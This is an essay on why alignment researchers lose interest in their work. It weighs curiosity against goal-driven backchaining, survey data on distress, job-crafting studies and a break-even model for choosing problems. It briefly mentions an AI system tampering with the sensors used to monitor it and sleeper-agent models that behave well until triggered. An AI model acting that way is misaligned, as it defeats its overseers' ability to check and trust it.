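Tsvi's dialogue refers to Logan Strohl's *My Model of EA Burnout* (January 2023), a post about burnout among effective altruists. Strohl thinks this burnout usually comes from years of serving the values people believe they should have while neglecting the ones they do have. Strohl uses "values" to mean whatever moves a person to act.

*My Model Of EA Burnout* describes a hypothetical person who values, among other things, novelty, beauty, comfort, excitement and the wellbeing of others. The person learns that a nuclear war, a pandemic or AI might kill everybody, and is more frightened than ever. Over a couple of years they change their career, friends and hobbies to suit the new cause, and give up designing computer games because games won't save the world. Gradually they become less able to do anything at all. They panic at the thought of work, and can't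 bring themselves to care even about excellent opportunities.

Strohl says that recovery is probably possible even from severe burnout, reports having made "a decent job of it", and warns that it takes years, perhaps a decade. Strohl advises building a life around one's own values and giving what is left over to impact, but acknowledges that some people's values may match the cause they work for, and that burnout has other causes.

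A weakness of Strohl's model is that it can explain either outcome after the fact. If someone burns out, Strohl can infer that they were serving values they didn't really hold, and if they thrive, that the values were their own. To test the model, a researcher would have to classify people's values beforehand and see who burned out later. One reader described an imaginary man called Bob, who discovers effective altruism, realises that impact is what he always cared about most, and feels more motivated than ever after rearranging his life around it. The reader suspected that many people try to become Bob because they feel they ought to. But if people like Bob exist, a career change that exhausts one newcomer could energise another.

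Adam Shimi, in *The True Goal Fallacy* (June 2025), gives a more specific account of his own burnout. It began when his company made him a team lead. His job was to set the team's goal, but he believed there was one correct goal that he had to discover. He pestered his bosses with questions and searched their answers for clues. He would choose a goal, find reasons why it was wrong, and switch to another, feeling terribly guilty that he couldn't get it right. He adds in a footnote that the problem at hand also threatened extinction. One of his bosses told him plainly that nobody knew the right way forward, but he didn't absorb this until about a year and a half later. By then he had burned out, given up the post and returned to work in what he calls a "hobbled" state.

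Shimi advises picking a decent goal and keeping it long enough to learn from the results. He borrows an example from Richard Rumelt's book *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy*. In the 1960s, the engineers designing an unmanned moon lander didn't know whether the moon's surface was powder, crystal needles or boulders, so nobody could defend one design against another. Phyllis Buwalda, who directed studies of future missions, let them get to work by writing a specification that described a surface much like the desert of the American Southwest. She reasoned that if the real surface was much worse than that, nobody would be spending much time on the moon anyway.

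Shimi's backchaining went wrong at the choice of goal. In the lie-detector example, he got no further than step 2 or 3 before starting again. He blames his need to understand things, rather than boredom, because it kept him thinking when he should have chosen. A very curious person may therefore be worse at backchaining than someone who is content with a rough answer, especially if they have to set the goal as well as pursue it.

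### Curiosity within a goal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, has given a different account of how the two motives can work together. In November 2018 it finished a series on embedded agency, the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Most theories of rational decision treat the decision-maker as outside the world, like a player outside a video game, but a real AI system is part of the world, and the world can change it.

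*Embedded Curiosities*, the closing post in a MIRI series, explains why the series presented its subject as a set of puzzles. Researchers had usually justified such work by the risk from AI, which tempted people to look for a direct link between each problem and a particular disaster. Most of the problems had no such link. The broader concern was that developers who build powerful systems with confused ideas of what an agent is will be in a bad position. Researchers could therefore choose the area because of AI risk and follow their curiosity in choosing problems within it.

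MIRI also gives a practical reason to be curious some of the time. People who want to reach a result tend to lean on shaky premises to get there sooner, while curious people go back and check them. Suppose a safety plan requires a lie detector. A researcher who wants the plan to succeed has a motive to believe the detector works, but a curious colleague is more likely to ask whether it has only learned to recognise unusual place names. On this account, curiosity improves the work even of someone who doesn't enjoy it.

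The post says, though, that intellectual curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for choosing these problems. It treats curiosity as a way of looking at them that a researcher with a practical purpose can adopt or set aside. Tsvi would doubt that this works, since he thinks people can't play for the sake of a goal. Neither offers examples that would settle the question, but the six playful months that one of Tsvi's readers described fit MIRI's view rather well.

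### Working for months without headway

Interest may also fade because the problem is too hard. At the end of 2024 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, argued that the field had drifted towards easy problems because people who choose hard ones tend to drop out. Alice, one of two newcomers he invented to illustrate this, takes up the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to governance work. She might instead have continued without progress until she burned out or lost her funding.

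Bob takes up debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon gets some small results, feels he is getting somewhere, and keeps his funding. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter. But funders can see results much more easily than they can judge whether those results will help humanity survive, so after some years the field consists mostly of people like Bob.

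A third invented researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. For a moment she wonders how anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She can't see where to start, so she finds a reason to go back to something easier. Wentworth calls this flinching, and doesn't think better arguments would fix it, because people always find another reason. He would instead recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who can often see where to start.

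If Wentworth is right, persistence is a poor sign of good work in alignment. Bob lasts longer than Alice because he picked a problem that gives him results, and he need not be motivated by curiosity or concern for the world. The account also fits the idea that people need to feel competent to stay motivated. But Alice, Bob and Carol are illustrations, and Wentworth says he is speculating about other researchers' thinking.

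Other researchers objected to his verdicts. One said that nobody had shown that work on latent knowledge or debate was hopeless, and that people too often give up at the first apparent obstacle. Another guessed that researchers who stick too long with a doomed approach have done as much damage as those who choose easy problems. Some readers recognised themselves. One had stopped trying to turn out papers and was much happier. Another had worked alone and without funding on the hard version of the problem for months at a time, and had burned out each time. This reader had chosen the problem freely, but that wasn't enough to sustain the work. Isolation and lack of money probably contributed to the burnout as much as the problem did.

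One researcher blamed MIRI's pessimism for discouraging people. After the institute more or less declared defeat, people tended to reason that if MIRI was right they were doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong. Such despair, like doubt about one step between the research and its goal, is mainly a risk for researchers who work only for the end goal.

### Researchers whom the goal sustains

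Backchaining is common in the field, and many who do it seem content. One researcher had recommended starting from existing methods and looking for quick ways to improve them. He later added that backchaining was the standard approach among alignment researchers and that he was excited about it too. He had used it in research on sleeper agents, AI models that behave well until a particular signal appears. If backchaining regularly made researchers lose interest, we would expect many more complaints, although people who lose interest may leave without saying so.

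Some people seem to become interested in a topic because it is useful. One of Tsvi's readers wrote, "I'm curious about useful topics and uncurious about unusefuls ones." Tsvi, who has argued hardest for play, conceded that some lucky people begin an activity because it is useful and end up enjoying it deeply. He said he can do this only partly because his standards of usefulness are so demanding. This suggests that a goal does less harm when people use it to choose a direction than when they use it to judge every step.

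Others say the goal got them working in the first place. A commenter on a post about mental health in the field, discussed below, argued that stress and hard work have the same source. People believe the stakes are high and too few people are working on the problem, so they change careers, work hard and become anxious. Making the stakes seem lower to relieve their anxiety might therefore also reduce their effort.

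Another researcher distinguished two groups among people who aren't yet good at alignment research. Some are excited about it, stay motivated for years, and may well improve. Others do it from a vague sense of obligation, and this researcher worried about them most, because creative work probably needs some enthusiasm. Someone replied by describing how that obligation feels. A person who believes the world will burn unless someone solves the problem sees any day off as a betrayal, but they also think they aren't good enough to solve it, so working brings no relief either.

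One working researcher advises starting with the goal and then following curiosity. He thinks most well-executed research is useless because it goes in the wrong direction. But once a researcher has good intuitions, he says, the most productive state is to forget about the eventual paper and run whatever experiments satisfy their curiosity. He also thinks beginners should probably choose something that motivates them and teaches them a lot over something "maximally important" that they can't yet do well. He offers this as advice and doesn't report how anyone's interest changed, but it implies that curiosity becomes a better guide as skill grows, and that the goal should influence the choice of subject more than the choice of each day's experiment.

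Alignment researchers disagree about which motive to look for when hiring. In an exchange about how to define the field, one argued that interpretability teams, which study the internal workings of AI models, should prefer someone fascinated by neural networks to someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds the networks dull. He cited Darwin, Newton and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability whom he described as unusually interested in the networks themselves. Another researcher would rather hire the person who cares. He cited Sam Marks, who tries to make interpretability useful, but acknowledged that Marks builds on the work of people who didn't choose their research by working backward from a goal.

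A third researcher said that Olah's work was nearly irrelevant to alignment because of his motives. So the researchers agreed that Olah was curious but disagreed about whether his research had helped. The same kind of disagreement would make it hard to compare what curious and impact-minded alignment researchers have achieved. The historical examples don't help much either, because equally curious people who discovered nothing are rarely remembered.

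### Who writes these accounts

People choose whether to write about their motives, and those with a painful story have more reason to. Suppose 1,000 researchers backchain and 50 of them lose interest. If one in five of those 50 writes about it, and one in 100 of the other 950 writes that all is well, each group produces about 10 posts. Half of the posts would then describe lost interest, although only one researcher in 20 had lost interest. The bias can also run the other way, since people who lose interest and leave the field may never visit the forum again.

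The writers also influence one another. Tsvi cites Strohl, and the readers who described losing their curiosity were commenting on a post that had just given them words for it. Ten such comments are weaker evidence than ten people's separate answers to a neutral question. Many of the commenters also don't mention their jobs, so some may be students or interested outsiders.

Memory is as much of a problem here as it was with the shelter workers. Shimi wrote well over a year after the events, once he had a theory of what had gone wrong, and the reader who remembered being curious at 11 was describing childhood. The accounts are still good evidence that the experience exists, and they include details that a survey designer might not think of, such as asking "is this useful?" within seconds of having an idea. They can't show how common the experience is, or whether backchaining causes it.

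### What surveys have counted

In 2024 AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported on surveys of about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who worked on other things. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself, found nearly all of them through forum posts and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One respondent took part mainly to raise money for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher.

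Alignment researchers and effective altruists both scored higher than the general population on openness to experience, the personality trait closest to curiosity, and on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as worry. The alignment researchers valued compassion significantly less than the effective altruists did. None of this measures why they do research. But if people who worry easily are drawn to the field, it will have more burnout than other fields even if the work doesn't cause it. About 60 percent of the alignment researchers had been involved for less than two years, which is too short a time to learn much about whether their interest lasts.

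Alignment researchers who were asked which kinds of research looked promising favoured interpretability and tests of AI systems, and were least excited about theory. AE Studio suspects they prefer work that brings visible, measurable progress quickly, which is close to Wentworth's complaint. The company has an interest in this explanation because it wants more people to pursue neglected approaches. The researchers may also be right about what is promising.

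*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 forum post, summarises a more recent survey about distress, using figures that the psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg discussed on a podcast. The median respondent reported six problems. Fifty-nine percent reported burnout and 56 percent guilt. Just over half said that their problems had hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and most complaints were of long-lasting strain.

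A reader used an AI model to find comparable figures for academics early in their careers.

| Problem | People in AI safety | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud | 60% | 42% often had such thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% in one study and 17% in another had symptoms |
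| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% in one study and 24% in another had symptoms |
| Considered leaving | 45%, including those who considered cutting back | 51%, over mental health problems related to work |

The academic figures come from several studies that used different questions, so small differences between the columns mean nothing. The table makes it harder to claim that fear of extinction causes most of the distress, since academics in unrelated fields, such as medieval trade, seem to have similar problems.

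Readers disagreed about why the figures were similar. One thought AI safety should be less stressful than academia because it has plenty of money, and so attributed the similarity to the burden of thinking about catastrophe. Another replied that the money doesn't provide job security. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them short or part-time. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5 percent had done at least one more. MATS, a prominent mentoring programme, tracked 18 fellows for five months after their extended fellowships. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed.

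MATS also reports that about 80 percent of its former fellows still work in AI safety. That figure may overstate persistence because, as the same reader pointed out, it counts people who move from one temporary post to the next as having stayed. The comparison with academia suggests that much of what feels like fading motivation may come from insecure work, as it did for the laboratory staff whose funding lapsed.

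Nobody in these surveys reported whether their curiosity had changed. The most common complaint, difficulty switching off from work, fits constant concern for the goal better than boredom, and so does the high rate of guilt. But a person can lie awake worrying about AI and still find the next day's experiment tedious, so a survey of distress can't replace asking researchers directly about their interest.

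The 45 percent who had considered cutting back or leaving may also have differed in their reasons. One may be exhausted, another may be bored, and a third may think their employer is making the danger worse. Someone who resigns for that last reason still wants to have an impact, and may be acting on that motive more faithfully than colleagues who stay. They may even miss the work. A study that counted every resignation from an AI company as a loss of interest would misclassify them.

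### When AI does the hands-on work

The accounts so far mostly describe people who ran their own experiments and wrote their own code. AI agents now do much of that work, and researchers have barely begun to ask how this affects their interest. One commenter on an alignment researcher's notes about mastering a problem described how their feelings changed over a day or so. At first, letting a language model gather the background and do the task felt fast and productive, while learning the background themselves felt slow. Later, they felt lost in whatever the AI had built, but rewarded and clear-headed when they had done the learning. This resembles the online experiments in which people's interest fell when they went back to working alone, except that this person had lost their understanding of the problem itself.

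The nearest survey is of mathematicians. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (October 2026), 69.9 percent of respondents said that over the last couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. About 260 people answered the closing questions. Struck by this figure, the organisers urged journal editors, hiring committees and senior mathematicians to take early-career researchers' worries into account.

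The survey asked about the chance of staying in mathematics, which depends on whether universities keep hiring mathematicians as well as on curiosity, so the answers don't show that mathematicians lose their curiosity once a machine can find the proof. People worried about AI were also probably more likely to respond, and a lower probability can mean a fall from 95 percent to 90. Still, pure mathematics is about as far from backchaining as research gets. If so many of its young researchers doubt their future in it, curiosity doesn't protect a career from changes in who or what makes the discoveries.

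Alignment researchers might react differently to an agent that runs some of their experiments, depending on their motive. Dev, who is bored by work he believes in, should be glad if the agent takes over fitting classifiers and the detector arrives sooner. Anna, who enjoys the problem, would lose some of the experiments she likes, but she could also learn the same afternoon why the detector fails on medicine and be free to ask a harder question. Much would depend on whether she still understood the answer well enough to be puzzled by it.

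## Why interest fades, and when that should change the choice of problem

Alignment researchers who have written about losing interest blame duty, isolation, intractable problems and exhaustion, often several at once. The right remedy depends on the cause. A researcher can make a serious mistake by giving up an important problem when they only needed a few weeks' rest, or by continuing to rest when the problem will never suit them.

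### Five explanations

Suppose a researcher has worked on the lie detector for a year and no longer cares why it fails on medicine. The loss of interest has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something different about what would bring it back.

| What went wrong | After a holiday | After a new topic | After a clear result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt replaced interest | Little change, because they felt guilty throughout | Interest returns until the new topic becomes a duty too | Relief more than pleasure | Fixed hours, and no daily demand to justify the work |
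| Someone else chooses the questions | Interest lasts until the next assigned task | Interest returns only if they chose the topic | Little change | More say over questions within the same goal |
| Too little feedback to feel competent | Little change | Interest returns if answers come faster | Interest returns, even if the answer is no | Nearer goals, and contact with users |
| The topic suits their skills badly | Little change | Interest returns and lasts | A brief lift | A neighbouring problem that uses what they know |
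| Overwork exhausted them | Interest returns in everything, hobbies included | Little change | Too tired to enjoy it | Rest, then shorter hours |

These predictions are inferences from the theories and accounts described above, and nobody seems to have tested them on researchers. One person's interest can also fade for several reasons at once, so a mixed result is likely.

### Guilt and compulsive work

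Psychologists distinguish workaholism, or working hard and compulsively, from engagement, or working with energy and absorption. In *De motivatie en prestatie van werkverslaafde, bevlogen en opgebrande werknemers*, Nijhuis, van Beek and colleagues (2012) found among 680 employees of a Dutch bank that workaholism was associated mainly with introjected motivation, the kind driven by guilt, and engagement mainly with interest. *Workaholic and Work Engaged Employees* (2011) reports that, in a sample of 1,246 Dutch employees, those who were both workaholic and engaged worked the longest hours but did not have the highest levels of burnout. So a researcher driven by guilt is probably at less risk of burnout if they still enjoy the work.

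Taris, van Beek and Schaufeli (2020), in *The Motivational Make-Up of Workaholism and Work Engagement*, tested whether guilt makes people work compulsively by surveying 314 Dutch employees twice, six months apart. Neither guilt nor interest at the start predicted how compulsively people worked later, but people who worked compulsively at the start had less interest and more guilt six months later. The sample came from visitors to a careers website, and fewer than a fifth of those invited to the second survey answered it. If the pattern is real, a researcher who feels guilty and works every weekend might be helped more by stopping at six o'clock than by trying to reason their way out of the guilt.

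Loving the work does not protect people from burnout if the love is compulsive. *Perceived stress and harmonious passion* summarises studies that separate harmonious passion, which people can set aside when they choose, from obsessive passion, on which their self-esteem depends. Among teachers in Spain, Pakistan and Canada, obsessive passion was associated with more burnout. A curious researcher who feels worthless on days without a discovery has much the same problem as one who feels guilty about the end of the world.

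### Choice, feedback and fit

Taris and his co-authors also found that employees whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were met had more interest and conviction six months later, and less guilt. But they pooled the three needs, so their study can't separate the effects of a lack of choice from those of a lack of feedback. A researcher whose interest has faded could compare the two in a month, first running an experiment they chose that gives no answer for weeks, then an assigned one that gives an answer within a week. If the assigned experiment does more for their interest, the problem was probably a lack of feedback.

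Lack of feedback is the more likely cause in alignment, because the end goal provides almost none. Academics commonly complain about this too. *The value of job crafting for work engagement* (2019) describes a workshop for staff at a technical university. In interviews held before the workshop was designed, four academics and four support staff were consulted, and both groups wanted more feedback on their performance. One way to get feedback is to meet a user, as the fundraising callers met a scholarship student.

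A poor fit is harder to detect, because almost any new topic is interesting for a few weeks. A fair test takes months. *How I made my career choices* describes how an AI safety researcher spent about a year and a half trying different roles while building skills, a process the researcher calls bumpy but very valuable for finding out what they enjoyed most. The kind of work changed as they went through a doctoral programme, a MATS fellowship, an independent research group and two organisations, but they wanted to do technical work on AI safety throughout.

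People sometimes think they have lost interest in a topic when they actually dislike their daily tasks. *Burnout and intentions to quit the practice among community pediatricians* describes a survey of 238 Israeli paediatricians, in which burnout rose with the gap between the activities that satisfied them and the ones that filled their time. They did a lot of administration, which they disliked, and little research and teaching, which they enjoyed. Similarly, a researcher who studies lie detectors but spends four days a week repairing code may conclude that the topic bores them when they have hardly had a chance to think about it.

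### What a holiday can show

The evidence is inconsistent on how much a holiday helps and for how long, so taking one is not a simple test for exhaustion. *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!* (2023), a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 1,428 people, found that holidays improved well-being by 0.25 standard deviations, and that the gain was gone after the first week back. *I need a vacation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 studies, found a large effect that faded more slowly. UNC Charlotte's *Ryan Grant explains how vacation time impacts employee well-being* (2026) puts the average duration of the benefit at 43 days.

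On either estimate, holidays make people in general feel better, so even a researcher bored by an unsuitable topic would feel better in the first week back. That improvement doesn't show that overwork caused the loss of interest. Comparing interest in the problem with interest in everything else after about six weeks is more informative. If the researcher is cooking, reading and seeing friends again but still dreads opening the results on medicine, exhaustion isn't the whole explanation.

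The test doesn't work for people who keep thinking about work on holiday. Ryan Grant, the lead author of the 2025 meta-analysis, says in the University of Georgia's *Vacations are good for employee well-being, and the effects are long lasting* that they "might as well be at the office". Difficulty switching off was the most common complaint in the survey of people in AI safety, so many of them may never have had a holiday without thinking about work.

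Rest also has to be followed by a change in hours, or the exhaustion will return. *Changes in working hours and burnout levels among physicians* followed doctors between 2020 and 2024 and found that those who cut their hours had fewer symptoms of burnout, although other changes in their lives could explain part of this. Smaller breaks may help too: according to ICDA's *Don't Let Passion Lead to Burnout on Your Team*, an article by researchers on passion at work, employees who took one extra day off returned with more passion than usual the next working day.

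Only one of the five explanations, a poor fit, clearly calls for a different problem. A researcher can address the other four without giving up the lie detector. If that fails, the researcher has to decide how much loss of interest to accept in order to work on an important problem.

### Westover's calculation

Alek Westover studied mathematics and computer science at MIT, published in theoretical computer science, and now works at ARC, an AI safety research organisation. Before joining ARC, he wrote on his blog that he used to believe he could make himself excited about lots of things. He had thought that enjoying something depended mostly on being good at it and acting excited, and that a little practice would provide both. He had since become less confident of this, and had worked out what he would lose by working without excitement.

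Suppose that trying to work on important things makes a person's expected impact 1,000 times larger, but enjoying the work less makes them half as productive.

1,000 × 0.5 = 500

The important work is still worth 500 times as much. In this calculation it is worth more whenever it is more than twice as important, so the estimate of its importance could be almost 500 times too high without changing the answer.

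Westover didn't trust the result. A few people or projects may account for most of the value of trying to do good, and in that case halving someone's productivity may reduce the good they do by far more than half. He also suspected that the numbers were made up, and felt that people shouldn't have to choose between doing good and having fun.

The calculation is also limited because it compares trying to do good with not trying. That comparison can be a reason to enter a field like alignment, but a researcher whose interest has faded is usually choosing between problems inside the field, which are unlikely to differ a thousandfold in any way people could know in advance. If another alignment problem is half as important but the researcher would be fully productive on it, it is also worth 1,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 500, and the work is more pleasant. The calculation leaves out time as well. A person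 who is half as productive at a job they dislike is more likely to leave it.

### A break-even model

A simple way to include time is to multiply three things:

value = importance × yearly output × expected years

If a person has the same chance q of quitting at the end of every year, they work the first year for certain, the second with probability 1 − q, the third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/q, which is the expected number of years worked. A 10 percent chance of quitting gives 10 years, and a 30 percent chance gives about 3.3.

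Dev, the invented researcher, is convinced that his work on the lie detector matters, but it mostly bores him. He could stay with it or go back to a puzzle he loves, the strange way a small network does arithmetic. All the figures here are invented too.

| | Importance | Yearly output | Chance of quitting each year | Expected years | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic puzzle | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
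| The lie detector | 10 | 60% | 30% | 3.3 | 20 |

The lie detector comes out ahead, 20 to 10, even though it bores him. To find the break-even point, divide the value of the puzzle by what Dev would produce on the lie detector if it had an importance of 1:

10 ÷ (0.6 × 3.3) = 5

Dev should stay with the lie detector if he thinks it is more than five times as important as the puzzle. The threshold is that high mainly because he might quit, which reduces the value of the lie detector by a factor of 3, while his lower output reduces it by a factor of 1.7. So he would gain more from making the work bearable for longer than from working faster. Cutting his yearly chance of quitting from 30 to 20 percent would raise the value of the lie detector to 30, while raising his output from 60 to 80 percent would raise it only to about 27.

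### How the answer moves

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only one of them. The last column shows the minimum ratio of the lie detector's apparent importance to the puzzle's at which Dev should stay.

| Changed assumption | Lie detector | Puzzle | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| The lie detector helps only if four uncertain steps all hold | 8.2 | 10 | 12 |
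| Only exceptional results count | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing counts until the sixth year | 3.4 | 5.9 | 18 |
| Quitting means burnout and five lost years | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Only the next five years count | 17 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

The four steps in the lie detector's backchain had about a 41 percent chance of all holding, so an importance of 10 is worth 4.1. If Dev's 10 already allowed for this doubt, he shouldn't discount it again. But people tend to talk about their plans as if everything will work, and if Dev's 10 assumed that, the puzzle is the better choice.

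The problem that looks most important is often one whose importance the researcher has overestimated. If the true differences between problems are about as large as Dev's typical errors in estimating them, he should halve the apparent gap on a logarithmic scale. His best guess then falls from 10 to the square root of 10, or about 3.2, which is below the break-even point of 5. (The average of the plausible values is somewhat higher, because a few of them are very large.) The same correction reduces Westover's 1,000 to about 32, still far above 5. So a tenfold gap is a weak argument for dull but important work, though a gap as large as Westover's is a strong one.

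The row on exceptional results reflects Westover's worry about heavy tails. Dev's output might be 60 percent of normal in experiments run, but much lower in insights that change how people see the problem. The row is based on the assumption that he has 30 percent as many of these insights as normal, which is roughly the pivot penalty for the largest moves. The two problems are then worth the same. If deep results also take years, persistence matters even more. Dev has a 17 percent chance of still working on the lie detector after five years, compared with 59 percent for the puzzle.

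Someone who expects the decisive years for AI to come soon has little reason to plan for a ten-year career, so a motive that lasts three years is nearly as good as one that lasts longer. This may be the most reasonable defence of working from alarm. But it depends on the forecast being right, and someone who has believed for a decade that only three years remain will have worn out for nothing.

Another assumption in the model is that Dev's research career ends when he quits. If he could go back to the puzzle with his skills and enthusiasm intact, he would lose almost nothing by quitting, and it would make sense to try any problem more than about 1.7 times as important as the puzzle. The burnout row covers the opposite case. Strohl thinks recovery takes years, so how someone leaves a problem may matter as much as whether they leave. This is an argument for leaving a dull problem early, while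 they still have some interest left for the next one.

The biggest simplification is that Dev has only two choices. Suppose he could also study why the detector fails on medicine, a related problem that is half as important as building the detector but absorbing enough that he would work at 90 percent output with a 15 percent chance of quitting.

5 × 0.9 × 6.7 = 30

That is a better choice than either the lie detector or the puzzle. Westover had a similar backup plan. If he couldn't work at ARC, he meant to do research in theoretical computer science, his own field, and stay open to questions there that would help AI safety. A researcher who has tried the remedies and is still bored should therefore look for a neighbouring problem before leaving the field, and should leave only if the problem they love still comes out ahead on estimates they would be willing to show to someone who disagrees.

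### Reshaping the job

Of the remedies in the first table, psychologists have most directly tested letting people rearrange their own work. In job crafting, as they call it, employees change their tasks, their dealings with other people, or how they see the job. *Differential associations between job crafting dimensions and work engagement* reports that earlier meta-analyses found people who do this to be more engaged, to a degree that depends on what they change. Engaged people may also find it easier to rearrange their work, so trials are more informative.

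For *Getting Unstuck* (2023), Berg, Wrzesniewski and colleagues ran two-hour workshops for 149 employees of a large American technology company. Employees drew their jobs as blocks, with larger blocks for tasks that took more time and energy, and then drew a better but realistic version. Some workshops encouraged people to change their tasks and relationships to suit their abilities, some to change their abilities to suit the job, and some to do both. Managers and colleagues, who didn't know which workshop anyone had attended, rated how happy each person seemed at work before the workshop and again six weeks and six months after it.

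| What people planned to change | Before | Six weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Only the job | 4.52 | 4.84 | 4.61 |
| Both | 4.59 | 4.42 | 5.22 |

Only the employees who planned to change both were happier six months later, by 0.58 standard deviations. Berg and colleagues think that people who change only one soon run out of small improvements and get used to those they have made. For Dev, changing both might mean handing the routine runs to an AI agent, taking over the design of the medical questions, and learning enough medicine to write good ones.

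The evidence from Berg and colleagues is limited because they assigned whole workshops to the three versions, and only 28 people in the group that did best had ratings at six months. Everyone attended a workshop, so the study can't show whether any version is better than no workshop. An online version with 398 randomly assigned employees gave a similar result, but only 165 of them remained at six months. Two members of the team have a financial interest in a related exercise. Although the employees seemed happier, their managers and colleagues did not rate them as significantly more effective at six months.

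The university staff mentioned earlier are more like researchers, since about 42 percent of the 119 people in that trial were academics. Half of them took a four-hour workshop and set themselves weekly goals. Six weeks later, they were more engaged than a matched comparison group, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The workshop had no direct effect on how they rated their own job performance, but those who had begun to ask for more advice and feedback did report better performance, which again suggests that researchers lack feedback. Some participants said they were too busy to look for new challenges, so an exhausted person may need to cut their workload first. A third of the participants dropped out, and the trial was not randomized.

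A larger randomised trial, reported in *Effects of a Job Crafting Intervention Program on Work Engagement*, was less encouraging. It gave 138 Japanese employees two two-hour group sessions and a follow-up by e-mail or letter, and compared them with 143 who had neither. Sakuraya, Shimazu and colleagues (2023) corrected the original figures in *Corrigendum*, putting the gain in engagement at 0.15 standard deviations after three months and 0.03 after six. Neither differed reliably from zero. But the sessions hardly led people to rearrange their work, so the trial shows that a short course may fail to change how people work, and gives little evidence about whether those who do change it become more engaged.

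Burnt-out people may find it hard to keep up changes to their jobs. In *Effects of a Nurse–Manager Dualistic Intervention (NMDI) Program on Work Engagement*, burnt-out intensive-care nurses in a programme reshaped their jobs more than a comparison group did, but three months later the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### A day a week for curiosity

Experienced researchers often give the plausible advice to reserve part of the week for whatever interests you. In *Career Fit and Burnout Among Academic Faculty* (Shanafelt, West and colleagues, 2009), 465 doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota reported how they spent their time and which activity they found most meaningful. Of those who spent less than 20 percent of their time on that activity, 53.8 percent had burnout, compared with 29.9 percent of the others. *What Should Primary Prevention in Burnout Look Like?* uses this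 result to argue that hospitals should let doctors pursue curiosity-driven projects alongside their core work.

The survey doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Patient care was the most meaningful activity for 68 percent of the doctors and research for only 19 percent, so for most of them, more time on that activity would have meant more of their ordinary job. Only about 50 doctors fell below the 20 percent line. A line at 10 or 15 percent separated the groups equally well, and across the whole range, time spent on the activity was barely correlated with burnout. Burnout may also affect which activity doctors choose, because a doctor worn out by patients may stop finding them meaningful and name an activity they rarely get to do. And because this was a single survey, it didn't test what happens when doctors are given a free day.

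If Dev spends his free day, one in five, on the arithmetic puzzle, and the puzzle contributes nothing to the lie detector, he loses a fifth of his output on the important problem. Under the model, he would have to last 4.2 years instead of 3.3 to make up for this, so the free day would have to cut his yearly chance of quitting from 30 percent to 24. That is a modest change, and a smaller one would be enough if the puzzle sometimes gave him an idea about the detector.

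A change of that size would be hard to detect. If a trial gave a random half of its researchers a free day and counted who had quit after a year, it would need about 1,700 people to have a good chance of distinguishing a 24 percent quitting rate from a 30 percent one. That is more than half the number of research fellowships that AI safety training programmes expected to offer in 2026. A smaller trial could survey participants every month about their interest in their main problem, which would show sooner whether the free day revives that interest or is merely pleasant.
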